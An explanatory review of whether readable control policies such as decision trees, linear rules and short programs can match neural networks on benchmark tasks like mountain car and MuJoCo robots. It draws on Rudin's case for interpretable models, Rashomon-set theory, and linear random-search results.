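# Whether interpretable models can match black-box performance in high-stakes control

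## Control policies, neural networks and models a person can read

A control policy is a rule that turns measurements into actions for a machine. A thermostat's policy turns a temperature into "heat on" or "heat off", and a walking robot's policy turns joint angles into torques. Some policies are short enough to read. Others are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers (the weights), and nobody can work out what they will do by reading them. Engineers call such a model a black box, a term that also covers a simple model whose owner keeps it secret. A policy is interpretable if a person can read the computation that produces its actions.

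Researchers disagree about whether a control policy that people can read must perform worse than a neural network. Some think that in control, as in other high-stakes decisions, a readable policy can do as well if somebody searches for it properly. Others think that a machine with many sensors and several motors needs a rule too complicated for anyone to read, so requiring a readable one would make the controller worse.

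The first claim comes from an argument that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin published in 2019. *SPOT* (2025), which presents a method for fitting decision trees to control tasks, applies it to control policies, arguing that explanations added to a network afterwards can be incomplete or misleading, so using a policy that needs none is more direct. For the same reason, the policy to judge is the one that would run the machine, which is still the network when a readable model only approximates its behavior.

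Control is high-stakes when a bad action can injure people or wreck equipment and nobody has time to check the action before it takes effect. A person can't check each action of a controller that acts twenty times a second, so any human review has to happen beforehand, on the policy itself. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) gives self-driving vehicles and industrial robots as examples, and argues that operators who understand a policy can monitor it, step in and debug it. Most of the evidence, though, comes from simulations, where a robot's fall injures nobody and damages no equipment.

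### The control loop

Gymnasium's *Basic Usage*, the introductory page of a software library widely used for these experiments, describes control as a loop. The controller observes the current state, the numbers that describe the situation at that moment, and its policy picks an action. The world (here a simulator) responds with a new state and a reward, a number that scores the step just taken. The loop repeats until the run ends. If a run lasts T steps and r_t is the reward for step t, the return is the sum r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. Training algorithms often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where γ is perhaps 0.99, but researchers normally publish the undiscounted sums.

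In control, each action changes the next state, so a small mistake can carry the machine into a situation that its policy handles badly, which leads to a larger mistake. A model that estimates whether a patient will return to hospital within a month does not have this problem, because its answer for one patient does not change the next patient's data. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) reports the problem in small policies fitted to copy neural networks. Policies that learned only from states the network had visited scored worse than those that also learned from states they had reached themselves, where the network supplied the right action.

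Mountain car, a task from Andrew Moore's 1990 doctoral thesis, shows a second difference. A car sits at the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. As Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* page sets it out, the state has two variables, position (from −1.2 to 0.6, with the flag at 0.5) and velocity (from −0.07 to 0.07). There are three actions: push left, coast and push right. Every step costs one point and the run stops after 200 steps, so the return is simply minus the number of steps. Two equations give the next state, with push equal to −1, 0 or 1:

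```
new velocity = velocity + 0.001 × push − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)
new position = position + new velocity
```

The engine can add at most 0.001 to the velocity in a step, while the steepest slope subtracts 0.0025. A car that starts by driving to the right stalls and rolls back. It has to climb the left-hand hill first and gather speed on the way down. This takes it away from the flag and loses one point per step, and the benefit comes only much later. The policy's early actions therefore make sense only in light of the later ones, a dependence that one-off predictions don't have.

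### Four kinds of readable policy

A good rule for mountain car is to push whichever way the car is already moving. Marton and colleagues trained a decision tree on a version of the task where the push can be any number between −1 and 1, and that was the main rule in the tree that came out, with the car's position deciding how hard to push. Trees from their method returned 94 on average, against 95 for a neural network. For the three-action version, the bare rule looks like this:

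```
Is velocity below 0?
   yes: push left
   no:  push right
```

This is an axis-aligned tree, a decision tree in which each test compares one variable with one threshold. The end points, which hold the actions, are called leaves. The number of leaves is the usual measure of a tree's size, and this tree has two. If the car is at position −0.5 with velocity −0.02, it is near the valley floor and rolling left. Its velocity is below zero, so the tree selects a push to the left. The equations then put the car at position −0.521 with velocity −0.0212, and the policy runs again on those numbers.

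A linear policy has no branches. It multiplies each state variable by a fixed weight and adds up the results. When the actions are real numbers, such as torques, each sum is itself an action. When the actions are choices from a list, each choice gets a sum as its score and the highest score wins. Kohler and colleagues print one for mountain car:

```
left  =  0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575
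coast = −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.630
right = −0.763 × position +  8.237 × velocity + 0.054
```

For the same car, at position −0.5 and velocity −0.02, the linear policy scores left at 0.71, coast at −0.98 and right at 0.27, so it pushes left, as the tree does. If the car slows to −0.005, the tree still pushes left, but the linear policy scores right above left (0.39 to 0.24) and starts to turn the car round before it has stopped.

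Subtracting the score for right from the score for left shows why. Left beats right whenever

1.732 × position − 39.067 × velocity + 0.521 > 0,

and that is a single test on a weighted sum of both variables. A tree built from tests like this is an oblique tree. At position −0.5 the switch from left to right comes at a velocity of about −0.009. Farther up the left-hand hill, at −0.9, it comes at about −0.027. On a chart of position against velocity the boundary is a slanting line, and an axis-aligned tree can only imitate a slanting line with a staircase, adding leaves for every stair. An oblique tree can therefore be much smaller for the same behaviour. The price is that each test takes more effort to read, and with 17 variables in the sum it takes a good deal more.

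The last kind is a short program. Like the others, it can contain tests and weighted sums, but it can also store intermediate results, keep data from earlier steps and use other formulas. A mountain-car program might calculate from the car's current speed how high it will coast, and push only if that height is below the flag. People write some of these programs by hand, and search algorithms find others. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), an AI coding agent wrote them from the simulator's source code.

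Any of the four can become too large to read. Kohler and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier interpretability work that a very deep tree can be harder to read than a compact neural network.

### The benchmark tasks

Many papers use the same few tasks, most of them from the library that *Gymnasium* (2024) describes. In cart-pole, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced, and the controller earns one point for every step survived, up to 500, according to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* page. In pendulum, the controller applies a single torque to swing a rod upright and hold it there. In lunar lander, a craft fires its engines to settle on a pad, earning 100 points for a safe landing and losing 100 for a crash. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* page describes two versions of the task, one with four on-off choices and one with two real-valued throttles.

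The simulated robots run in a physics simulator called MuJoCo. OpenAI's *Benchmarks for Spinning Up Implementations* used five of them to test its teaching code, and the same five recur in work on readable policies. Swimmer is a jointed chain in a fluid, Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional runner with two legs, and Ant has four legs and moves in three dimensions. All five are continuous control tasks, meaning that actions are real numbers.

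Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* page lists HalfCheetah's 17 state variables, which are the height and tilt of the body, the angles of six joints, and nine velocities. Every 0.05 simulated seconds, the policy sets six torques, one for each joint. A run lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds, so the policy sets 6,000 torques per run.

The table gives the size of each task and some of the returns that researchers use to judge a policy. The registered thresholds are the success marks set in the libraries. Those for Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant come from *Mujoco (gym)*, part of the documentation for EnvPool, another library that runs these tasks, and the rest come from Gymnasium. The next column gives the thresholds that Kohler and colleagues used, and the last gives the highest return that *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists for each robot.

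| Task | State variables | Action | Registered threshold | Threshold in the 2025 comparison | Highest network return listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 2 choices | 475 | 490 | – |
| Pendulum | 3 | 1 number | – | −400 | – |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 4 choices or 2 numbers | 200 | 200 | – |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 numbers | 360 | 300 | 347 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 numbers | 3,800 | 2,000 | 3,749 |
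| Walker2d | 17 | 6 numbers | – | 2,000 | 6,704 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 numbers | 4,800 | 3,000 | 8,718 |
| Ant | 27 | 8 numbers | 6,000 | – | 5,787 |

The figure of 27 state variables for Ant applies to version 4 of the task with its default settings. According to Gymnasium's *Ant* page, version 5 adds 78 contact-force readings, for a total of 105 state variables. This makes it hard to compare a readable policy for one version with a readable policy for the other.

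These sizes suggest that trees might struggle with continuous actions. In the version of lunar lander with four actions, a leaf can specify any of them exactly. In HalfCheetah, each leaf of an ordinary tree holds one fixed set of six torques, so a tree with 32 leaves can produce at most 32 different actions. A linear policy for the same robot needs 17 × 6 = 102 weights and can vary its torques smoothly. A neural network has far more parameters than either. In one recent design, from *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026), the first layer of the policy network takes in 512 numbers and puts out 512, which requires about 262,000 weights for that layer alone. Experiments are needed to determine how much the extra parameters improve return.

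Most of the networks in those experiments were trained with SAC (soft actor-critic), TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), PPO (proximal policy optimization) or DQN (deep Q-network). These algorithms all adjust the network's weights by trial and error to raise the return.

### Three bars for a match

Whether a readable policy "matches" a neural network often depends on which of three comparisons the researchers chose. They may report a match because the policy reached the solved threshold (the return, fixed in advance, at which a task counts as done), because it equalled a network of about its own size, or because it equalled the best network known for the task.

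On HalfCheetah, the registered threshold for solving the task is far below the returns that neural networks reach. The reward at each step is the robot's forward speed minus a tenth of the sum of its squared torques. Since torques stay between −1 and 1, that penalty never exceeds 0.6, and the return divided by 1,000 is roughly the robot's average speed in metres per second. The threshold of 4,800 is therefore a speed of about 5 metres per second. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* reports a return of 10,574 for TD3 after a million steps of training and about 17,400 for a later algorithm, TD7. A readable policy that just clears the threshold counts as solving HalfCheetah but runs at less than a third of the TD7 network's speed.

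On Pendulum, where returns are never above zero and higher is better, the decision trees of Marton and colleagues averaged −323 and their neural network averaged −191. The trees comfortably cleared the −400 threshold but still scored well below the network. On lunar lander, the trees averaged −57, far short of both the 200-point threshold and the network's 241.

Success thresholds also vary between sources. For Hopper, Gymnasium's *Hopper* page gives 3,800 and EnvPool gives 6,000. Kohler and colleagues chose 2,000 after finding the default too strict, since the PPO network available to them returned only about 2,200. A return of 2,500 would therefore count as a success in their study but a failure under either library's threshold. For Swimmer, Hopper and Ant, even the highest network returns in the table fall slightly short of the registered thresholds.

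The same-size comparison tests only whether a tree or a linear rule scores badly because of its form or because it is small. If a tiny network also scores badly, size is the more likely cause. Kohler and colleagues fitted trees of 4 to 128 nodes (usually counted as tests plus leaves) and networks no bigger than 16 × 16. On the classic control tasks, which in their study include cart-pole and lunar lander, the small networks tended to score higher than the other kinds of policy. Small policies in general nearly always kept up with the full-sized networks they copied on these tasks, but on average they did not keep up on the MuJoCo robots. What counts as the "same size" is debatable, because reading one weight in a network is different from reading one test in a tree.

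The right performance standard depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. A fixed threshold may be enough for an engineer who needs a lander to come down safely, provided it reflects what safety requires and wasn't just a convenient number in a software library. The stronger claim, that a model can be readable without losing any performance, requires comparison with the best known network, and that standard rises whenever someone trains a better one.

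## The 2019 case for interpretable models and the evidence behind it

For a long time, most people who built predictive models assumed that a readable model would be less accurate. The usual source for this view is the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 article "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures". Breiman contrasted statisticians who fit simple equations to describe how the data arose with people who fit whatever model predicts best. He preferred the second approach but wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods", and he called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. Breiman helped invent CART, the standard algorithm for fitting decision trees, and he graded trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. His random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, predicted better but were unreadable.

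Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (FICO), disagreed with Breiman in a published comment. He had found that models using 27 to 36 facts about a borrower did equally well on test data, and that a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception. Rudin (2025) recounts the exchange in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* and sides with Hoadley. She thinks Breiman also misjudged decision trees, because he assessed all possible trees by the ones the CART algorithm could find.

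CART chooses one test at a time and never revises earlier choices, so a better tree may exist than the one it finds. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Monk 2, a small standard dataset. CART grew a tree with 16 leaves that got 69.4% of the test cases right. A newer algorithm, which searches for the best balance of accuracy and size, found a tree with 9 leaves that got 73.2% right. A tree's low score may therefore be due to the algorithm that fitted it, and the same is possible for trees used in control.

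### Rudin's argument

Rudin set out her case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in May 2019. She usually calls a model interpretable if its form is constrained to make it useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the subject, though she offers no single definition for every field. A lender might require, for example, that a longer credit history never raises the predicted risk. For tables of data, the usual constraint is sparsity, meaning few variables and rules, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

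This definition includes some models that a person can't read from start to finish. Rudin counts one kind of neural network for images as interpretable. It compares parts of a picture with stored examples, such as the head of a typical sparrow, and adds up the similarities. A person can check those comparisons but can't follow the arithmetic that produces each similarity score.

Rudin objects to explaining a black box because the explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, so the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. An explanation that matches the black box on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box. For a controller that acts twenty times a second, such an explanation would predict the wrong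 action about twice a second.

An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still give the wrong reasons for them. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica's model depended on race, so ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. If so, ProPublica's model produced similar scores by using race directly when COMPAS did not.

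She calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She argues more narrowly that when the data are structured and each variable is meaningful, complex and simple models often perform about equally well after proper data preparation. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. She adds that she has yet to find a high-stakes problem that needs a complete black box. The problems she lists come from healthcare, criminal justice, energy reliability and finance, and all of them involve predicting an outcome rather than controlling a machine.

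Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model with the same performance exists. A weaker version would only require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The 2021 survey by Rudin and colleagues makes the first proposal stricter by requiring the deployer to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. That would be very hard to prove, since failing to find such a model doesn't show that there isn't one. Any company could meet the weaker requirement, and it would work for controllers as well as for credit scores.

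### COMPAS and the credit challenge

Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

```
if age is 18–20 and sex is male:               arrest
otherwise, if age is 21–23 with 2–3 priors:    arrest
otherwise, if there are more than 3 priors:    arrest
otherwise:                                     no arrest
```

An algorithm called CORELS produced the rule list from records in Broward County, Florida. CORELS finds the list that minimises the share of training cases it gets wrong plus a penalty λ for each rule. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) set λ to 0.005, so a list included a rule only if it corrected at least half a percent of the training cases. Over ten splits of the data into training and test sets, the lists predicted 66.5% of the test cases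 correctly. COMPAS predicted 66.0% correctly when a score of 5 or more out of 10 counted as a prediction of arrest. The results varied by almost two percentage points from split to split, so the half-point difference is too small to show that either was more accurate.

The short list also leaves less room for data-entry errors. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of them, most forms will contain an error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%, for 130 inputs). But the example is limited evidence about complexity, since COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if the company published it. The tie shows that courts gain no accuracy by paying for the secret model. We can't infer from it how three rules would compare with a large neural network, although Rudin cites other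 studies in which standard machine-learning methods did no better on re-arrest.

The credit example does include neural networks. In 2018 FICO released 23 facts about each loan applicant's credit history and challenged researchers to predict who would default and to explain the predictions. According to Rudin, the organisers expected researchers to build black boxes and then add explanations. Her team instead entered an interpretable model, reasoning in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) that each of the 23 facts was already understandable, so the whole model could be too.

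The team sorted the facts into ten groups, such as the length of the credit history. Within group k, the model adds up points for each fact and converts the total into a risk r_k between 0 and 1. It then combines the ten risks:

risk of default = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀)

Here b and the α's are fixed weights, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A loan officer can see how much each group contributed and then look inside the group to see why.

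In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared this model with many others over ten splits of the data. They ran most of the others both on the original numbers and after turning each number into a set of yes-or-no facts, as their own model does. About half the applicants defaulted, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | Accuracy, original numbers | Accuracy, yes-or-no facts |
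|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | – | 73.8% |
| XGBoost (many small trees added together) | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Best neural network | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Logistic regression (one weighted sum) | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Single tree from CART | 70.2% | 71.2% |
| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% |

The readable model ranked first, but its lead over XGBoost and the best neural network was well within the variation between splits, which was about two points. Preparing the data made more difference than choosing between a neural network and a weighted sum. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) later fitted a single tree with seven leaves to the same data. The tree took 8.1 seconds to find and was about 72% accurate, again close to the neural networks. These results are good evidence for Rudin's claim, especially as the dataset's organisers had not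 expected a readable model to compete.

### The Rashomon set

Two examples can't show that readable models will do well elsewhere. Rudin's more general argument uses another idea from Breiman's 2001 article. He noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four people describe the same crime differently. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the observation into a definition. Let F be a class of models, such as all trees up to a certain depth, and let L(f) be the loss of model f on the training data (its error rate, for example). If f* is the model in F with the lowest loss, and θ is a margin that the user chooses, then

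Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }.

With error rate as the loss and θ = 0.01, the set contains every model whose accuracy is within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to the set.

The argument that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model involves a complex class of models and a simpler class inside it. Suppose that every complex model has a simple model within some distance δ, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ. Suppose also that the Rashomon set of the complex class is large enough to include every model within δ of some good model. The simple model nearest to that good model is then in the set, so by definition its loss is within θ of the best. If the set contains several such neighbourhoods that don't overlap, it contains at least that many simple models.

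Semenova, Rudin and Parr also work through a version with random sampling. They assume that 1% of 100,000 models are good and pick 526 at random to serve as the "simple" class. The chance that all 526 are bad is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or one in 200. If only 0.1% of the models are good, the sample has to be about ten times larger for the same assurance. They admit that the example is artificial, since simple models are not a random sample and might all lie in a part of the class where no model performs well.

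A more serious limit is that practitioners can't check whether the guarantee applies, because it depends on how models would perform on the whole population, which nobody can observe. Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest running several unrelated algorithms on the data as an indirect test. If they all score about the same, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model is worth the effort. The credit data pass this test easily.

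The argument also weakens as the simple model shrinks. A tree with 4 leaves can't approximate an arbitrary complex model as closely as a tree with 400 can, so δ grows and the set has to be larger. Rudin and colleagues conceded in 2021 that accuracy almost always falls as models become sparser, particularly when they are extremely small, but denied that it must fall with interpretability in general.

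### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute the large Rashomon sets of so many datasets to outcomes that nobody could predict perfectly. For example, whether a released prisoner is arrested again depends partly on luck, such as whether a job becomes available.

Their explanation has four steps. First, noise in the outcomes makes each model's measured loss more variable. If a model is wrong on 5% of cases, randomly flipping one label in five makes it appear wrong on 23% (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8). With 1,000 test cases, the standard error of that measurement rises from 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points. Second, this makes overfitting more likely, because the model that looks best on the training data owes more of its apparent lead to chance and does worse on new data. Third, an analyst who checks the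 model on held-out data notices the problem and switches to a simpler class. Fourth, good models make up a larger share of a simpler class, so the good models may include even simpler ones.

Semenova and colleagues prove parts of this under stated assumptions and support the rest with experiments. As they flipped more labels in four real datasets, shallower trees did best on held-out data. Across 14 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as they raised the allowed tree depth from 1 to 7. When they added label noise to 12 datasets, the number of trees within the margin rose on average. They acknowledge that their evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental, since they have no tight mathematical bounds.

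This work made Rudin's claim more specific. In 2018 the claim covered structured data with meaningful variables. By 2025 she was adding that the outcomes should be noisy, and warning that the Rashomon effect may be weaker where they are not. She writes that very complex neural networks dominate on problems without noisy outcomes, such as identifying whether a photograph contains a chair.

### Tables in 2025 and 2026

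Newer comparisons on tabular data show small gaps between interpretable and black-box models on most datasets and large gaps on a few. *XNNTab* (2025) reports macro F1 scores on seven datasets. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. On five of the datasets, the better of logistic regression and a single decision tree came within about 0.04 of the best black box. On the other two, XGBoost beat the tree by 0.942 to 0.844 and by 0.638 to 0.448. The 0.19 gap is far too large to be due to chance. Additive models or properly optimised trees might have narrowed it, since logistic regression and ordinary trees are the kinds of simple model that Rudin thinks Breiman relied on too much.

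*XNNTab* mainly presents a third option, a neural network with an added sparse autoencoder, a component that separates the network's internal signals into features people can describe. It scored 0.634 on the dataset where the tree scored 0.448, nearly matching XGBoost, but on the other difficult dataset it scored 0.878 to XGBoost's 0.942. The layers that compute the features are still a neural network, so the model counts as readable only if a description of each learned feature is enough.

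Pretrained networks for tables are a newer competitor. Developers train such a network on a great many tables in advance, and it can then make predictions for a new table from that table's examples without further training. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) tested one of them, TabICL, on 55 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. TabICL averaged 83.3% accuracy when it combined several runs and 83.1% with a single run. Three modified versions, which predict by taking a weighted average of known outcomes, scored between 82.8% and 82.9%, about half a point below the combined runs. With these versions, a user can see which past cases influenced a prediction and by how much. But the weights depend on a network that turns each case into 512 numbers, so the user can follow only the last step of the prediction.

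The largest of the recent studies, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), ranked sixteen interpretable methods against each other on 216 datasets. It therefore can't settle how they compare with black boxes, but it shows how much the choice of interpretable method matters. Explainable boosting machines (a kind of additive model) and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting numbers. Methods that explicitly optimise for small model size took significantly longer to train.

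Rudin's claim still holds for many tabular datasets, especially where chance limits how accurately any model can predict. It does not hold for all of them unless "interpretable" includes models that are partly neural networks.

### From tables to control

The definition of a Rashomon set is not limited to tabular data. For a control task, the set could contain every policy whose return is within some margin of the best. This set appears to be large for easy tasks. Rudin and colleagues show a small decision tree that balances the pole in cart-pole, and note that many reasonable policies exist for the task, including some that treat left and right differently. However, several assumptions behind the argument may fail on harder tasks.

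When a model makes predictions from a table, a small change to the model usually causes only a small change in its loss. If it gets one extra case in a thousand wrong, its accuracy falls by a tenth of a percentage point. In control, a similarly small change can matter much more. Suppose a walking robot earns one point per step for up to 1,000 steps, and its policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of making a mistake that causes a fall and ends the run. The robot will average about 632 points. A simple policy can therefore agree with an excellent one almost everywhere and still perform much worse. This example is pessimistic because a controller receives feedback after each action and can often correct a mistake at the next step. How often depends on the machine, and a robot on one leg has less room for error than a cart in a valley.

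The proofs also assume that the cases are independent of one another and that the model does not affect which cases it receives, but neither assumption holds for a controller.

The argument from noise offers little support for using simple policies in simulated robots. The simulator calculates each new state from fixed equations, and most of the randomness is in the starting position. An experimenter who worries about overfitting can run the simulator for longer instead of choosing a simpler class of models. Good simple policies may still exist, but the theory gives no reason to expect them. Mountain car, for example, has no noise in its equations either, and its two-leaf rule works well. Semenova and colleagues prove that, for a standard kind of linear regression, adding random noise to the inputs raises the Rashomon ratio. That result may be relevant to real machines, which have imperfect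 sensors, but it too is about independent cases with one number to predict.

Inputs are less of an obstacle to interpretability for the simulated robots than for many real ones. Each of HalfCheetah's state variables, such as a joint angle, is as meaningful as an entry in a credit report. A car that steers from camera images doesn't receive such variables. For raw data like images, the 2021 survey acknowledges that neural networks have the advantage and recommends interpretable ones, which a person can check in part.

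The greatest difficulty for trees may be producing continuous outputs. Most of the theory, and both of Rudin's main examples, concern yes-or-no answers, where a model's output only has to be on the correct side of a threshold. A HalfCheetah policy has to get the size of six torques right. The Rashomon argument requires a simple model close to every complex one, and a small tree, which chooses from a short list of fixed actions, is not close to a policy that varies its torques smoothly. A linear policy might be, so whether an interpretable policy can match a black box could depend on the kind of interpretable policy.

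In their survey of interpretable machine learning, Rudin and colleagues list reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produces most neural-network controllers, as the last of ten open challenges. They argue that it is harder than ordinary prediction because the learner has to collect its own data, rewards can arrive long after the actions that earned them, and the number of possible policies is enormous. As far as they knew in 2021, no general method produced policies that were both interpretable and good.

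One of their open questions is under what assumptions an interpretable policy as good as the black box exists. They mention a 2018 method that wrote policies as short programs, which performed slightly worse than the neural networks the method started from. They note that the programs may have done worse because each approximated a network, or because no short program does the job well. They wanted a quick test to distinguish these explanations, comparable to running several algorithms on a tabular dataset and seeing whether they perform about equally well.

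The same uncertainty affects the best-known objection to Rudin's position, which comes from medicine. In this hypothetical case, a patient has to choose between a human surgeon and a robot surgeon that makes fewer fatal mistakes but that nobody understands. Many people would choose the robot. Doctors already prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown they are effective, and on this view a good trial should count for more than an explanation.

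Rudin answers in part that test results can mislead. The survey describes a model for selecting embryos in fertility treatment whose published score was too high because the test set included many obvious cases. Her original paper cites a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which identified the type of equipment and had nothing to do with the patient's body. She argues that an interpretable model would have exposed the problem. This is a good reason to want readable policies as well as trials, especially for controllers tested in a simulator, but it is not a reason for the patient to accept the surgeon with the worse record.

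In the survey, Rudin and colleagues mainly reply that the choice disappears once someone builds an interpretable robot surgeon that is just as good. They see no reason to expect an interpretable robot to be worse, because interpretable models have matched black boxes on difficult image benchmarks. But those benchmarks test whether a model can recognise what is in a picture. A robot surgeon also has to move its instruments, which is continuous control, and the researchers had no comparable result to cite for that.

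## Linear controllers on simulated robots, 2018 to 2025

The closest result came from simulated walking robots, three years before the survey appeared. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) reported that linear policies could compete with the neural networks of the time on the MuJoCo robots. Each policy was a single table of weights, which they adjusted by trying random changes and moving in the directions that helped.

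This surprised people because linear policies are known to be ideal only for much simpler machines. The best policy is linear if the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and action, and penalties grow with the squares of both. Legged robots don't meet the first condition, because the forces on them change abruptly whenever a foot hits the ground. Rajeswaran and colleagues had trained linear policies for the same robots in 2017, but with a more elaborate method.

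### Random search, step by step

The weights form a matrix M with one row for each torque and one column for each state variable. The search goes as follows:

1. Set every weight in M to zero.
2. Draw N random matrices δ₁, …, δ_N of the same shape as M.
3. For each δ_k, run the robot once with the weights M + νδ_k and once with M − νδ_k, where ν is a small fixed number. Call the two returns r_k⁺ and r_k⁻.
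4. Keep the b directions whose better run scored highest and discard the rest.
5. Update the weights and go back to step 2:

M ← M + (α / bσ) × Σ (r_k⁺ − r_k⁻) δ_k

α sets the size of the step, and σ is the standard deviation of the 2b returns. If adding δ_k helped more than subtracting it, M moves in the direction of δ_k, and otherwise it moves in the opposite direction. Dividing by σ matters late in training, when a small change to a good policy can make the robot fall and the returns vary widely. Without this division, the updates for Humanoid, a robot shaped like a person, would eventually have been a thousand times larger than at the start.

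Mania and colleagues added two adjustments. They rescaled each state variable by its running mean and standard deviation, so that a variable ranging from 90 to 100 would not outweigh one ranging from −1 to 1. They could not train Humanoid without this. During training, they also left out the bonus that some robots get for staying upright, though they included it when measuring final returns. Humanoid gets 5 points a step for not falling, so standing still for a whole run earns nearly 5,000. With the bonus included, the search tended to converge on standing still.

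### What the linear policies scored

The first returns in the table are for linear and neural network policies after the same amount of training. The network returns are for SAC, except on Swimmer, where the return is for PPO. All the network returns are approximate because Mania and colleagues read them off other researchers' charts. The last column gives the return of the best linear policy from any of their settings, as listed in *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, the version they presented at NeurIPS later that year.

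| Robot | Weights | Training steps | Linear policy | Neural network | Best linear policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 16 | 1 million | 361 | 110 | 365 |
| Hopper | 33 | 2 million | 3,306 | 3,000 | 3,909 |
| Walker2d | 102 | 5 million | 4,205 | 3,500 | 11,389 |
| HalfCheetah | 102 | 10 million | 5,024 | 11,500 | 6,722 |
| Ant | 888 | 10 million | 2,072 | 2,500 | 5,146 |
| Humanoid | 6,392 | – | – | – | 11,600 |

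The linear policies earned higher returns than the network on three robots and slightly lower returns on Ant. On HalfCheetah, even in 2018, they earned less than half the network's return. Their return on Humanoid, however, was the highest that Mania and colleagues had seen reported for any method.

The best linear policies for Swimmer and Hopper exceed the registered thresholds of 360 and 3,800, while the highest network returns listed earlier narrowly miss them. The best linear policy for Walker2d also scores well above the 6,704 listed for a network. However, each linear score is the best of many attempts, while published network returns are usually averages over several training runs. The linear scores also come from the first version of the tasks, which have since changed. When Mania and colleagues repeated the search from 100 random starting points, it succeeded about 70% of the time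 on most robots but only 20% on Walker2d. Needing many attempts is less of a problem for a deployer than for a researcher comparing algorithms, because the deployer needs only one good policy and can test it before use.

Later networks improved on earlier results mainly on HalfCheetah, where the best linear policy runs at about 6.7 metres per second and the TD7 network runs at more than 17.

In a blog post published with the first version of the paper, Recht (2018) concluded that the MuJoCo tasks are easy. To save computing time, the simulator smooths out the moment of contact between foot and ground, and that moment is what makes walking difficult. He thought that even the best Humanoid policy had a "very goofy gait that might not work in reality". If he is right, the scores show that these benchmarks don't need neural networks, but not whether real legged robots do.

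### Reading 102 weights

A linear policy for HalfCheetah has 102 weights and, once the rescaling is folded in, six constants. Each weight has a definite meaning. For example, the weight linking body tilt to the front thigh is the extra torque on that joint for each radian of tilt. An engineer can check whether its sign makes sense, and can compare weights to see which joints a faulty sensor would affect most. Nobody can interpret a single weight in a large neural network this way. Calculating one action by hand is tedious but possible, since it takes 102 multiplications.

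The gait is much harder to infer from the matrix, because it arises as the torques change the state and the state changes the torques a thousand times, with all 17 variables moving together. Mania and colleagues found linear Humanoid policies that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl, and a person would have to run the simulator to tell which was which. A Humanoid policy maps 376 state variables to 17 torques, so it has 6,392 weights. Reading them at one per second would take an hour and three quarters.

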